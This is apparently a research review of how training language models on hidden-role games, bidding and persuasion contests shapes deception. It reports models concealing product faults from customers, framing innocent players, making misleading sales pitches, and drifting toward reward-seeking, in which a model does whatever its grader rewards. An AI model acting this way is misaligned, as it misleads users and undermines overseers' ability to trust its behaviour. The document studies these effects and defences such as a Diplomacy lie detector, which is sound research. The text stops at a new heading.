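In Melting Pot and Concordia, agents meet unfamiliar partners in familiar kinds of games. Developers who train a language model on games usually want it to do well against new opponents, but also in games it has never played and in ordinary tasks such as answering a customer's questions. Each needs its own test, because a model can improve at one without improving at the others.

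It also matters whether training has changed a skill or a disposition. An agent that wins more often has gained a skill. To find out whether its dispositions have changed, researchers have to give it a choice outside the game, such as whether to admit that a product is faulty, and compare its choice with the one the same model made before training. This comparison is essential because language models broke many promises in Diplomacy without any training on the game.

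An agent can also behave well during training without having learned what was intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. Nobody could have noticed this until the coin was moved.

### Training on hidden-role games

The most informative study so far is *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). It used hidden-role games, in which a few players secretly belong to an opposing team and the majority has to find them by talking.

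In this version of Werewolves, two werewolves face four villagers. Each night, the werewolves choose someone to kill, and a villager called the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf. Each day, every living player speaks once and the group votes to execute someone. The villagers win if they eliminate both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the survivors. Teammates win or lose together, so the model, which learns to play both roles, gains by sharing what it knows as a villager and by misleading the villagers as a werewolf.

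The researchers also trained on Undercover, where two players hold a different secret word from everyone else, and Insider, where one player secretly knows the word the others are trying to guess. They kept three more hidden-role games for testing. In Spyfall, a spy tries to pass as someone who knows a secret location. In Resistance, two spies sabotage missions. In Chameleon, one player pretends to know a secret word.

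Training had two stages. First, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to imitate the moves of three stronger models in games they had won. Then it learned by reinforcement learning. It took one seat, frozen copies of the imitator played its teammates, and the larger model Gemma-3-27B played the other team. The researchers ran each starting position eight times and gave each game the score

(r − average of r) / standard deviation of r,

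where r is the result, and the average and standard deviation cover the eight games. If the model wins two of the eight, each win scores about 1.73 and each loss about −0.58. Training then makes all the model's messages in the winning games more likely and all those in the losing games less likely. Apart from a penalty for unreadable moves, the reward depended only on who won, so the model earned nothing for honesty or for lying as such.

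### How far the skill carried over

He and colleagues tested each version of the model on the same 720 starting positions, half of them from the held-out games. The model now controlled a whole team and again played against Gemma.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wins in training games | Wins in held-out games |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with a strategy guide | 41.7% | 42.8% |
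| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

The strategy guide, which GPT-5 wrote, is a useful control because an untrained model might only have needed good advice. The imitation stage is also a useful control because it taught the model the format and some of the habits of good players. Reinforcement learning helped in the held-out games, but neither the guide nor the imitation stage clearly did.

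The 54.4% overstates the typical result, because it comes from the point in the main run, after 180 updates, when the model did best on the held-out games. After 240 updates, the model won more of the training games (85.6%), but its held-out wins had fallen to 44.7%. In a repeat of the run, held-out wins reached 51.4% early on and then dropped to 38.1% by update 180, slightly below the imitator. Ten further runs with a lighter version of the method ended at 45.8% on average. All ten finished above the imitator, so some skill probably carries over to similar games, but a typical gain is closer to 6 points than to 15.

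The late decline occurred mainly in the hidden roles. Resistance spies need missions to fail, and they sabotaged 98% of the missions they joined after 180 updates but 60% after 240. A caught Chameleon can still win by naming the secret word. In one such game, the model announced "I need to eat some cheese" and then guessed "moo", its own clue.

The skill also transferred little beyond hidden-role games. In a tournament of 17 games from five categories, the model's Elo rating rose by 42 points, and the clear gains were in the hidden-role category. A smaller and a larger model trained in the same way also improved at bargaining. None of the three changed significantly in games of bluffing or social strategy, or in simple games played from a payoff table. Similarly, in Hua and colleagues' negotiation tasks, practice at haggling mostly improved performance at haggling.

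### The deception that worked on only one opponent

The model had played only against Gemma, so He and colleagues repeated the test with a new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B. These results combine all six games.

| Side the model played | Gemma: after imitation | Gemma: after reinforcement learning | New opponent: after imitation | New opponent: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority | 44.4% | 61.1% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
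| Hidden | 51.9% | 74.4% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The majority side's improvement carried over in full, and the hidden side's did not carry over at all.

The majority side had mainly learned to pool information and vote together. Seers announced what they had found in 63% of their speeches, up from 35%, and the share of Werewolves rounds in which the villagers voted unanimously rose from 35% to 64%. These habits help against almost any opponent, but fooling someone depends much more on what the listener finds convincing, and the model had only learned what convinces Gemma.

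That explanation is plausible, but it gives little reason to expect that deception won't carry over. He and colleagues suggest that deceptive strategies may transfer if they are learned against a more varied pool of opponents, and a developer who wanted a stronger player would have good reason to provide one.

### From false statements to accusations

To see how the model deceived, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label the model's speeches without showing it which version was playing or who had won. Between imitation and update 180, the share of hidden players' speeches that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%, while the share that stated a known falsehood fell from 13% to 8%. An accusation is safer than a factual lie because nothing in the game's record can disprove it. In Resistance, for example, a spy said of a loyal player, "Robert's consistent push for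 himself is very suspicious".

The fall in known falsehoods excludes Undercover, where hidden players often copied the majority's description, pretending to have a word they did not. After 180 updates, they did this in half of their speeches. Framing an innocent player is also deception. Training therefore changed how the model deceived, but there is no good evidence that it reduced the amount of deception.

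These results are weak evidence about the model's dispositions, because a player in the werewolf role has to mislead people to play the game. To test those dispositions, He and colleagues used AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from the person it is talking to, such as a known fault in a product's zipper. Another model played the person and judged the assistant's answers in 290 dialogues.

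| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

A partial lie here means concealing the problem or being evasive about it. From imitation to update 240, partial lies rose from 27% to 45% of dialogues, while outright falsehoods, such as telling a customer that the broken zipper was fine, fell by 15.9 points (95% confidence interval 9.3 to 22.5). The share of truthful answers did not change significantly.

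This is the best available evidence that training on a social game changes how a model tends to behave elsewhere, and that the change resembles the one seen in the games. It also suggests that a style of deception can carry over even when skill at deceiving does not. The same training gave the hidden side no advantage over a new opponent, so a developer who checked only win rates would have missed the change in style.

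The cause of the rise in partial lies is less certain. The trained model took no action on about 4% of its turns in the dialogues, compared with 0.1% for the imitator, and a judge could easily mistake silence for concealment. That could explain part of the rise, though probably not most of it. Reinforcement learning of any kind might also make a small model more evasive. Training a second copy on games with no hidden roles, then giving it the same dialogues, would show how much the werewolf and spy games contributed.

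### Rewriting a strategy after losing a contract

Two other studies looked at competition for customers, where a third party decides who wins. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of language models bid for contracts. In its example, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can meet the budget but needs 21 days, while the other can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise what the client wants. The client, played by GPT-4o, has to rely on the bidders' claims and never learns whether the winner delivers.

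After five rounds, an agent reviewed them and revised its written strategy once. Its weights did not change, so this was closer to taking notes than to training. Among six models given no explicit permission to deceive, win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, and the share of messages containing deception rose from 36–64% to 48–78%. Human checkers mostly agreed with the automated judge about which messages were deceptive.

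Ying and colleagues say this deception emerged spontaneously, but the models had already deceived the client in 84–94% of sessions before they rewrote anything. The rise in win rates is also hard to interpret because, at the start, no model won more than 10% of contracts as either bidder, even though the client was told to choose one of the two.

The researchers then took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Agents that had been encouraged to deceive did best, and two of the three models won every time. Strategies developed under advice to be honest carried over less well, with Qwen winning 67% of the time. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception generalises and honesty is fragile. Yet 67% is at least three times the rate for agents without a revised strategy (11–22%). The agents advised to be honest also deceived, so both groups in the comparison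 were deceptive. In the scenarios where the agents advised to be honest developed their strategies, two of the three models made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that had received no advice.

All nine new scenarios were also bidding contests in which the client could not check anything. The study is therefore decent evidence that a written strategy for deceiving clients works in similar contests, but it gives no evidence about how the agents would behave in a different kind of task.

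### What competition did to sales pitches

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the weights of two small models by training them to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two messages at a time. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the winning messages. In the other method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both messages. El and Zou prompted the models to stay truthful.

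According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama-3.1-8B, but they come from different training methods.

| Model and training method | Head-to-head wins over the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, imitating winners | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
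| Qwen, imitating winners | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The 6.3% is the margin above an even 50% in the first row. The 14.0% is the relative increase in the second row, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. In one such pitch, the model described a watch case as soft silicone although the product description did not mention the material.

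Qwen became more misleading without selling noticeably more, so market success cannot fully explain the change. A model that trains on its own writing may drift away from the facts even without competition. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help separate this drift from the effect of competition.

The effect was larger on social media, where disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79% under text feedback. But disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though Llama also won more of its contests. So competing for an audience often, but not always, made these models less truthful.

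El and Zou also tested one trained model on people, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Its skill at selling carried over from simulated customers to real people. The dishonesty appeared with new products, candidates and news stories, but always in the task the model had trained on. El and Zou did not test whether a model that exaggerates in advertisements also becomes less truthful when it gives ordinary advice.

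### Cooperative and competitive games as reasoning practice

Other researchers use games to improve reasoning, and say little about how the trained models treat others. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses only zero-sum games, and Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a cooperative game in *MARSHAL*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker (a tiny form of poker), a small version of Hanabi, or all three. The model trained on all three improved in harder versions that were not part of its training, including a 22.9% improvement in a larger version of Hanabi.

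Yuan and colleagues then gave the models maths and science questions. Each model answered alone, in a debate where copies argued for different answers before a judge, or in a team where copies worked together. The scores are averages across seven benchmarks.

| Training games | Alone | Debate | Team |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| SPIRAL's zero-sum games | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
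| Noughts and crosses | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn Poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Small Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

They conclude that competitive games build skills for competition and cooperative games build skills for collaboration. The debate column fits this, but the team column does not, because the poker model did exactly as well there as the Hanabi model. The differences are also small. The all-games model's largest gain on any benchmark, in a debate or a team, was 10 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, or three more correct answers out of 30.

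In debates on one set of science questions, the all-games model less often ignored what the other agents had told it or wandered off the task. The social skill of listening to a partner seems to have carried over from games to ordinary questions. But every agent in these systems benefits from a correct answer, and none had to choose between its own interests and another's, so the results don't show whether Hanabi makes a model more cooperative, or poker makes it more deceptive, when interests conflict.

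Yuan et al. also compared self-play with training against a fixed expert. The poker model trained against the expert scored 0 in every other game, including a second form of poker. This looks more like an inability to produce valid moves than bad strategy, but it is still a severe case of narrow learning. He et al. found the opposite in hidden-role games, where training against a fixed Gemma model was more stable and self-play collapsed after about 90 updates. Neither method is reliably better for transfer, and training against a fixed opponent also risks teaching the model to deceive that opponent in particular.

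### Rewarding the disposition itself

Games reward good behaviour only when it helps to win, but training can also reward it directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI wrote realistic conversations around 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, and each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. The researchers used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and compared that model with one trained on ordinary data alone, with the same amount of computing.

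The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations from outside the training data, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. Many of the evaluations measured dispositions, such as whether the model deceives people or cheats on a task it cannot solve.

Two further experiments make this stronger evidence than anything from the games. In the first, the added conversations were all about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In the second, the researchers kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. None of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly,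 compared with seven under the original reward. The conversations were the same, so the reward must have made the difference.

The new model improved partly because it was more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model, and 2.7% in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. When the researchers counted only the questions that both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

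The new model also got better at science questions and programming, so part of its advantage may come from greater ability. A model that knows more makes fewer false claims even if it is no more honest. Ability is a less convincing explanation for the new model's behaviour under pressure. When a prompt told each model to give bad medical advice, the ordinary model's average score fell by 0.251 and the new model's by 0.119.

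The method may not work equally well on every model. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with their own data, but got much weaker ones on other models. They think their data may not have been good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

The evidence that direct training changes dispositions is clearly stronger than the evidence for game training, but Jagadeesh and colleagues did not compare the two, and the conversations did not involve rivals who could exploit an honest agent. It is unknown whether these traits would persist in a game of Diplomacy. A useful experiment would train one copy of a model on hidden-role games, another on beneficial traits and a third on both, then give all three the same dialogues about faulty products.

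### Why more variety could teach the wrong lesson

He and colleagues recommend training on more games and opponents. This should make it harder for a model to rely on one opponent's habits, but it may also favour a less desirable disposition.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for working out which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that, whatever the task was supposed to teach.

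If a model plays 1,000 rounds of Werewolves in training, a habit that helps only in Werewolves can be rewarded 1,000 times. If the rounds are split equally among 20 games, that habit can be rewarded only 50 times, while working out how each game is scored can help in all 1,000 rounds. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if training is diverse enough.

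In the game Werewolf, a reward-seeking agent would tell the truth when playing a villager and frame innocent players when playing a werewolf, because that is what each role rewards. It would probably also do well in held-out games and so pass the usual tests of transfer, even though it would be honest only while honesty scored well.

The direct evidence is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each that its grader rewarded one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose the rewarded behaviour more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran a similar test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find this effect. Reward-seeking therefore seems to be a possible but not inevitable result of reinforcement learning. Neither experiment trained models on social games, so the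 prediction remains untested in the setting most relevant to cooperative AI.

A trait can also spread without increasing the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a simulation in which the reward depends only on the quality of an action. A trait that has no effect on the reward but tends to occur in better actions becomes more common along with them. This could easily happen with He and colleagues' method, because a win reinforces every message the model sent in that game.

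One of their Werewolves games may be an example. The Seer said that two players were pushing for Shirley to be targeted, and the other villagers, including Shirley herself, repeated this word for word. The villagers then voted out a werewolf and won, so if this had been a training game, it would have rewarded the copying along with the vote. The copying was only silly, but a habit of vague accusation could spread in the same way, and researchers would not find it by reading the rules to see what the game rewards.

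Reward-seeking could explain part of the success of direct training, since a model that has learned to please graders should do well on evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly address this with 16 evaluations based on real users' conversations, which look less like tests. The new model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 over the full set. The smaller gain could mean that some of the improvement depends on the model recognising a test, or that ordinary conversations offer fewer chances to misbehave. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to the model before and after the beneficial-trait training could help to settle this.

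## Whether benchmark choice pushes research toward manipulation

Game training can change how a model deceives, as He and colleagues found, but somebody first has to choose the game. A popular benchmark could affect many models at once by steering what researchers try to improve. The worry is that contests in games such as Diplomacy and Werewolf lead researchers to build AI that is better at manipulating people. For that to happen, five things would have to be true:

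1. The score rewards manipulation.
2. Researchers work to raise the score.
3. Their agents become better at manipulation.
4. The agents can use this skill outside the game.
5. The skill would not have developed anyway.

If any of these is false, choosing a different benchmark would do little to prevent manipulation.

### What the leaderboards rank

The best-known public game leaderboards of 2025 and 2026 rank models by their results against one another. On Game Arena, which Google DeepMind launched with the data-science site Kaggle, models play chess, two-player poker and Werewolf. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explains that to succeed at Werewolf, a model must play both the werewolves, who lie about their role, and the villagers, who try to catch them. The leaderboard gives each model a single rating, so it does not show whether a model is better at lying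 or at catching liars.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a contest at NeurIPS 2025 that drew 944 agents from 76 teams. One of its four games was Secret Mafia, a relative of Werewolf. Another was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for three players, who could talk before each round. Players of this game normally try to collect as many points as possible, but here the player with the highest total got 1 at the end and the others got −1.

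If all three players cooperate throughout and finish with 60 points each, they tie for first place and each gets a score of 1. If one player instead wins by 31 points to 30 and 30, the winner still gets 1, although the group has earned 91 points instead of 180. The winner's place on the leaderboard may even improve, because the rating system gives more credit for a win than for a tie. The scoring therefore gives players a reason to gain the others' trust and betray it near the end.

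Rewarding wins does not necessarily reward manipulation, though, because an agent may find an easier way to win. Cicero won at Diplomacy mostly through tactics, although the game's publisher has promised that "the most skillful negotiator will climb to victory" (quoted in Lee, 2024, *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*). In the final stage of *MINDGAMES*, 50.3% of Secret Mafia games contained at least one error, such as an invalid move, and the organisers warn that a high rank there may partly reflect surviving other players' mistakes.

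Some contests are also designed to reward cooperation. Smith and colleagues chose mixed-motive scenarios for the Concordia contest because they consider such scenarios closer to real social life than pure competition or pure teamwork. The first condition therefore holds for some benchmarks, most clearly for hidden-role games, where one side cannot win without misleading the other.

### Do researchers follow the score?

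People who enter contests try to win them. One *MINDGAMES* team built about 25 versions of its Secret Mafia agent, tried approaches ranging from personality modelling to analytical reasoning, and settled on strategies for influencing other players. Another team's agent changed its tone to suit the state of the game, with aggressive and withdrawn among the options. Teams also worked on more routine problems, such as getting their agents to follow the rules. In Codenames, a word-guessing game, the share of games with an error fell from 85.4% in the open stage to 38.6% in the final.

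Contest entrants have already agreed to pursue the score, but the worry is about researchers in general. No study seems to have examined whether a popular game changes what they work on. Some may choose a game because they already want to study deception, in which case the game did not push them towards it.

For example, *SHADE* (2021), a funding notice from the US defence research agency DARPA for research on negotiating agents, gave the aim as "improved strategic decision-making, collaboration, and deception". Each award was worth up to $1 million. Seven teams spent 18 months building agents for Diplomacy, and the programme ended with a tournament between two people and five bots. Justin Drake of the Texas Advanced Computing Center described the goal as AI that could take part in "negotiation, coercion, and alliance formation".

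The project page for the University of Maryland's *ALLAN*, which was part of the programme, has a more defensive description, in which deception and collusion are complications that AI should help negotiators identify and address. DARPA's own notice is still strong evidence that at least one funder wanted AI to become better at deception, but the agency listed deception among its aims before the teams began work, so the notice is poor evidence that a benchmark caused this.

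Benchmark makers also have practical reasons for choosing these games. *Werewolf Arena* (2024) calls for benchmarks that test how well models use "cooperation, deception, and strategic communication" against one another. It adds that these contests need no human labelling and stay useful as models improve, since the opponents improve too. When Google launched Game Arena, it named Go and poker as the next games. Its *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* recommends them as tests of planning and reasoning. Kelly also cites safety as a reason for adding Werewolf, since researchers can use it to study a model's ability to deceive without real-world consequences.

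A count of papers could show whether research follows the benchmarks. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, could be a model for this count. For each paper that evaluates language models, it lists the behaviour studied, the game and the metric, and marks whether the metric measures outcomes, process or both. One paper measures the average contribution in a public-goods game, while another checks whether agents do what they said they would.

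Researchers could extend this table across many years and record whether each paper scores wins, group welfare, kept promises or lie detection. They could then check whether research groups turned to win rates and persuasion after adopting a game such as Werewolf, and compare them with similar groups that did not adopt it. If most Werewolf papers measured lie detection, the worry would look much weaker.

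Even a careful count would not show whether any agent became more manipulative. The count would also depend on unreliable measures, since Wongkamjan and colleagues, who studied Cicero's play, describe measuring persuasion, deception and cooperation as open problems.

### From a higher score to a usable skill

Much of the improvement agents make at these games is in honest roles. One *MINDGAMES* team raised its agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as a mafia member stayed between 88% and 96%. Another team reported a ninefold improvement for villagers and a 2.5-fold improvement for the mafia. Villagers started from a lower level and so had more room to improve. Several teams also found that models were reluctant to lie outright when playing the mafia, which the organisers attribute to earlier training that favours truthfulness.

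Further training may remove that reluctance, and the contests make such training easier. The *MINDGAMES* organisers released records of 29,571 games, including every move and the final rewards. IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* reports that people have downloaded TextArena, the software behind the contest, more than 65,000 times to train AI. The download count does not show what anyone trained, but it suggests that many people use the same games for testing and training.

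The evidence that agents can use the skill elsewhere is weaker. The model studied by He and colleagues became more evasive outside its games but no better at fooling a new opponent. At least for small models, then, training is more likely to change habits than to improve the general ability to manipulate people.

### Persuasion without games

Models may become persuasive whatever benchmarks researchers choose. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. They used general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with written instructions but no extra training.

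In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

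The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. The AI stopped outperforming the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in each conversation from about 37 to 12. The groups of human and AI persuaders that made more claims also changed more minds. This suggests that the AI's advantage came mostly from how much information it supplied, rather than from a better understanding of the listener, the skill that social games are supposed to teach.

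Another experiment tested whether people would act on what they heard. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, or had a neutral chat, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p and the fundraisers by 6.6p.

The effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

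Persuading people with accurate information is not manipulation. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. A dishonest user could therefore use the same persuasive ability to mislead people.

These results make it hard to blame games for AI's general ability to persuade. *Cooperative AI*, a personal post by a Cooperative AI Foundation staff member, accepts that the skills needed for cooperation also serve deception and extortion, but argues more broadly that other AI research is already developing those skills.

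One limit of this reply is that Hackenburg and colleagues tested open advocacy in a single conversation. Winning an ally's trust over many turns in order to betray it is a different skill. The experiments do not show that models acquire this skill without practice, though language models have broken promises in Diplomacy, which suggests that they already have some of it.

The other limit is that deliberate training can add to the persuasiveness models gain from general training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 17 models on 76,977 people in Britain. It concludes that future gains in persuasiveness are more likely to come from new post-training methods than from larger models. Post-training is the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A benchmark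 that encouraged such training could still do harm, even though models would be persuasive without it.

### Using Diplomacy to detect deception

Defenders of adversarial games also point out that someone has to learn to detect deception. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector for deceptive proposals in Diplomacy. The detector uses Cicero's value function, the part of the program that estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves.

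Suppose France asks Germany to move its army out of Munich and help France take Belgium, but France may march into Munich instead. Let player i be Germany and player j be France. The moves that France proposes for the two players are âᵢ and âⱼ. Germany's original plan is aᵢ, and the move France might secretly make is aⱼ. The detector calculates three values:

Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)

Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)

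Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Bait is what Germany would gain by accepting the proposal if France kept its word. Switch is how much worse Germany would do, having accepted, if France broke its word instead of keeping it. Edge is how much better France's betrayal would work if Germany had accepted than if it had not. If Germany expects a score of 0.20 under its own plan, 0.25 if both sides follow the proposal and 0.12 if it accepts and France breaks its word, the bait is 0.05 and the switch is 0.13.

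The researchers trained a classifier on these values and the wording of the messages. They tested it on 1,000 messages from games in which people had marked their own lies.

| Detector | Share of lies caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bait, switch and edge, with wording | 23.8% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging directly | 55.1% | 9.5% |

The detector caught 19 of the 80 lies and raised one false alarm, when Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept its promise. This illustrates that the three values measure temptation rather than intent. Of the 61 lies that the detector missed, 41 were statements such as false excuses and false assurances of loyalty, which contained no proposed move that it could extract. Llama flagged almost half of all the messages, far too many for its warnings to be useful, but it is a small model, so this result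 is weak evidence of how well current models could do.

Human reviewers agreed with 72.7% of the detector's flags on a second set of messages, from games that included Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted to catch as many lies as possible, and the detector does poorly at this. It would work better as an occasional warning that a player can trust.

DARPA funded this work too, through a later programme meant to make people pause before accepting suspicious claims. The detector is good evidence that research on winning at Diplomacy can also produce defences. But a liar could also use the edge formula to find the false proposal that would benefit them most. The researchers warn that their work may help future systems hide deception.

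A benchmark can measure deception and the detection of deception separately, as *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues) does using the game Werewolf. The paper starts from the premise that models deceive convincingly but are still weak at noticing when others do. A leaderboard that ranked models only on detection would give researchers less reason to make models better at lying, though it would still need skilled liars to test against.

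### Why cooperation and coercion use the same skills

The detector is a small example of a dual-use problem that affects all of cooperative AI. Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that progress on cooperation could also make AI better at deception and coercion. An agent that knows what others believe and want can use that knowledge to find a deal that suits everyone or to choose a lie they will believe.

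Commitment has a similar problem. Suppose Omar has 5 points, and Nina threatens to destroy them all unless he gives her 3. If she cannot bind herself to carry out the threat, Omar can refuse, because carrying it out would lose her 1 point and gain her nothing. If she can bind herself, Omar keeps 2 points by giving in and none by refusing, so he gives in. The same ability to bind herself would also let Nina make a promise that Omar could rely on.

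A contract that takes effect only when both sides sign it is harder to use this way, because Omar would not sign Nina's threat. But Nina could sign a contract with someone else to attack him. Dafoe and colleagues give similar examples of cooperation that harms outsiders, such as criminals building reputation systems and bidders fixing prices at an auction.

Cooperation sometimes depends on coercion, as it did among the Diplomacy agents that punished contract-breakers. An agent with this ability can also punish honest players for refusing unfair agreements.

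### Differential progress

The Cooperative AI Foundation responds to this problem with a policy of differential progress. It wants to fund research that makes faster progress on skills that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments than on skills that are just as useful for deception, manipulation or taking power from others. Clifton and Martin (2022) argued for this approach in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* and added that researchers would need rigorous definitions and measurements to know whether they were following it. Their work on both was at an early stage.

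It remains doubtful whether cooperative skills can be separated from manipulative ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation treats this as an open question, and its guidance on cooperation-relevant capabilities invites research into how far differential development is possible. One of its listed grants funds work on measuring AI's coercive capabilities, partly because some of them also make commitments more credible (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025).

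Researchers would not solve the problem by avoiding every game that rewards deception. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) says that fully cooperative settings are much less likely to score highly on impact, because the foundation believes the most important failures occur when agents have different goals. In those settings, an agent may also gain by deceiving or threatening others. A policy for discouraging manipulation therefore has to address what researchers measure and reward in a mixed-motive game, as well as which game they choose.

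Some of the foundation's grants take this approach. One project will test whether agents in Welfare Diplomacy can work with strangers to form stable coalitions that benefit everyone, and whether they can resist exploitation. Another studies how training could select for cooperative dispositions. In its $10 million call, the foundation asks for testbeds such as virtual marketplaces and workflows involving several organisations.

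Working on dispositions may be more promising than trying to separate the capabilities. A commenter on *Cooperative AI* suggests that an AI trained to be as good as possible at building trust probably could not also be the best at lying. This is a conjecture, and an agent could build trust in order to exploit it later. But OpenAI's experiments with beneficial traits show that direct training can make a model more honest while its abilities also improve. If that holds when rivals can exploit honesty, researchers could teach agents to understand and bargain with others without making them more willing to deceive.

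## Criteria for choosing an environment

Researchers often choose a game because other researchers use it. *Environment Design for Cooperative AI*, a master's dissertation (Amo, 2023), cites a review of papers on cooperative reinforcement learning from 2021. More than 60% of those papers used only one of two environments. A popular game makes results easier to compare, and the Cooperative AI Foundation thinks an established benchmark is often the efficient choice if it measures the target property precisely enough for the research question.

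### Start with the purpose

A team training an agent needs a game that rewards the behaviour it wants to see later. To measure a disposition, a team needs a game that gives the agent an incentive to behave badly but leaves it free to behave well. Research on defences against deception needs convincing liars, so the rules can require some players to lie. Werewolf, in which the werewolves have to lie, is therefore a good choice for studying lie detection but a bad one for training an honest assistant or measuring honesty.

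*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game designed to measure a disposition. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents who share one get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses 1 point. Only one agent knows which room that is, and nobody tells it to deceive the others or to warn them. It can get the top score of 2 whether it deceives them or warns them.

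Each of eight recent models played 49 games as the informed agent. They acted deceptively in 73% of games, but the rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. No role required deception, so these rates are much better evidence about dispositions than a win rate in Werewolf.

### Would a perfect player deceive?

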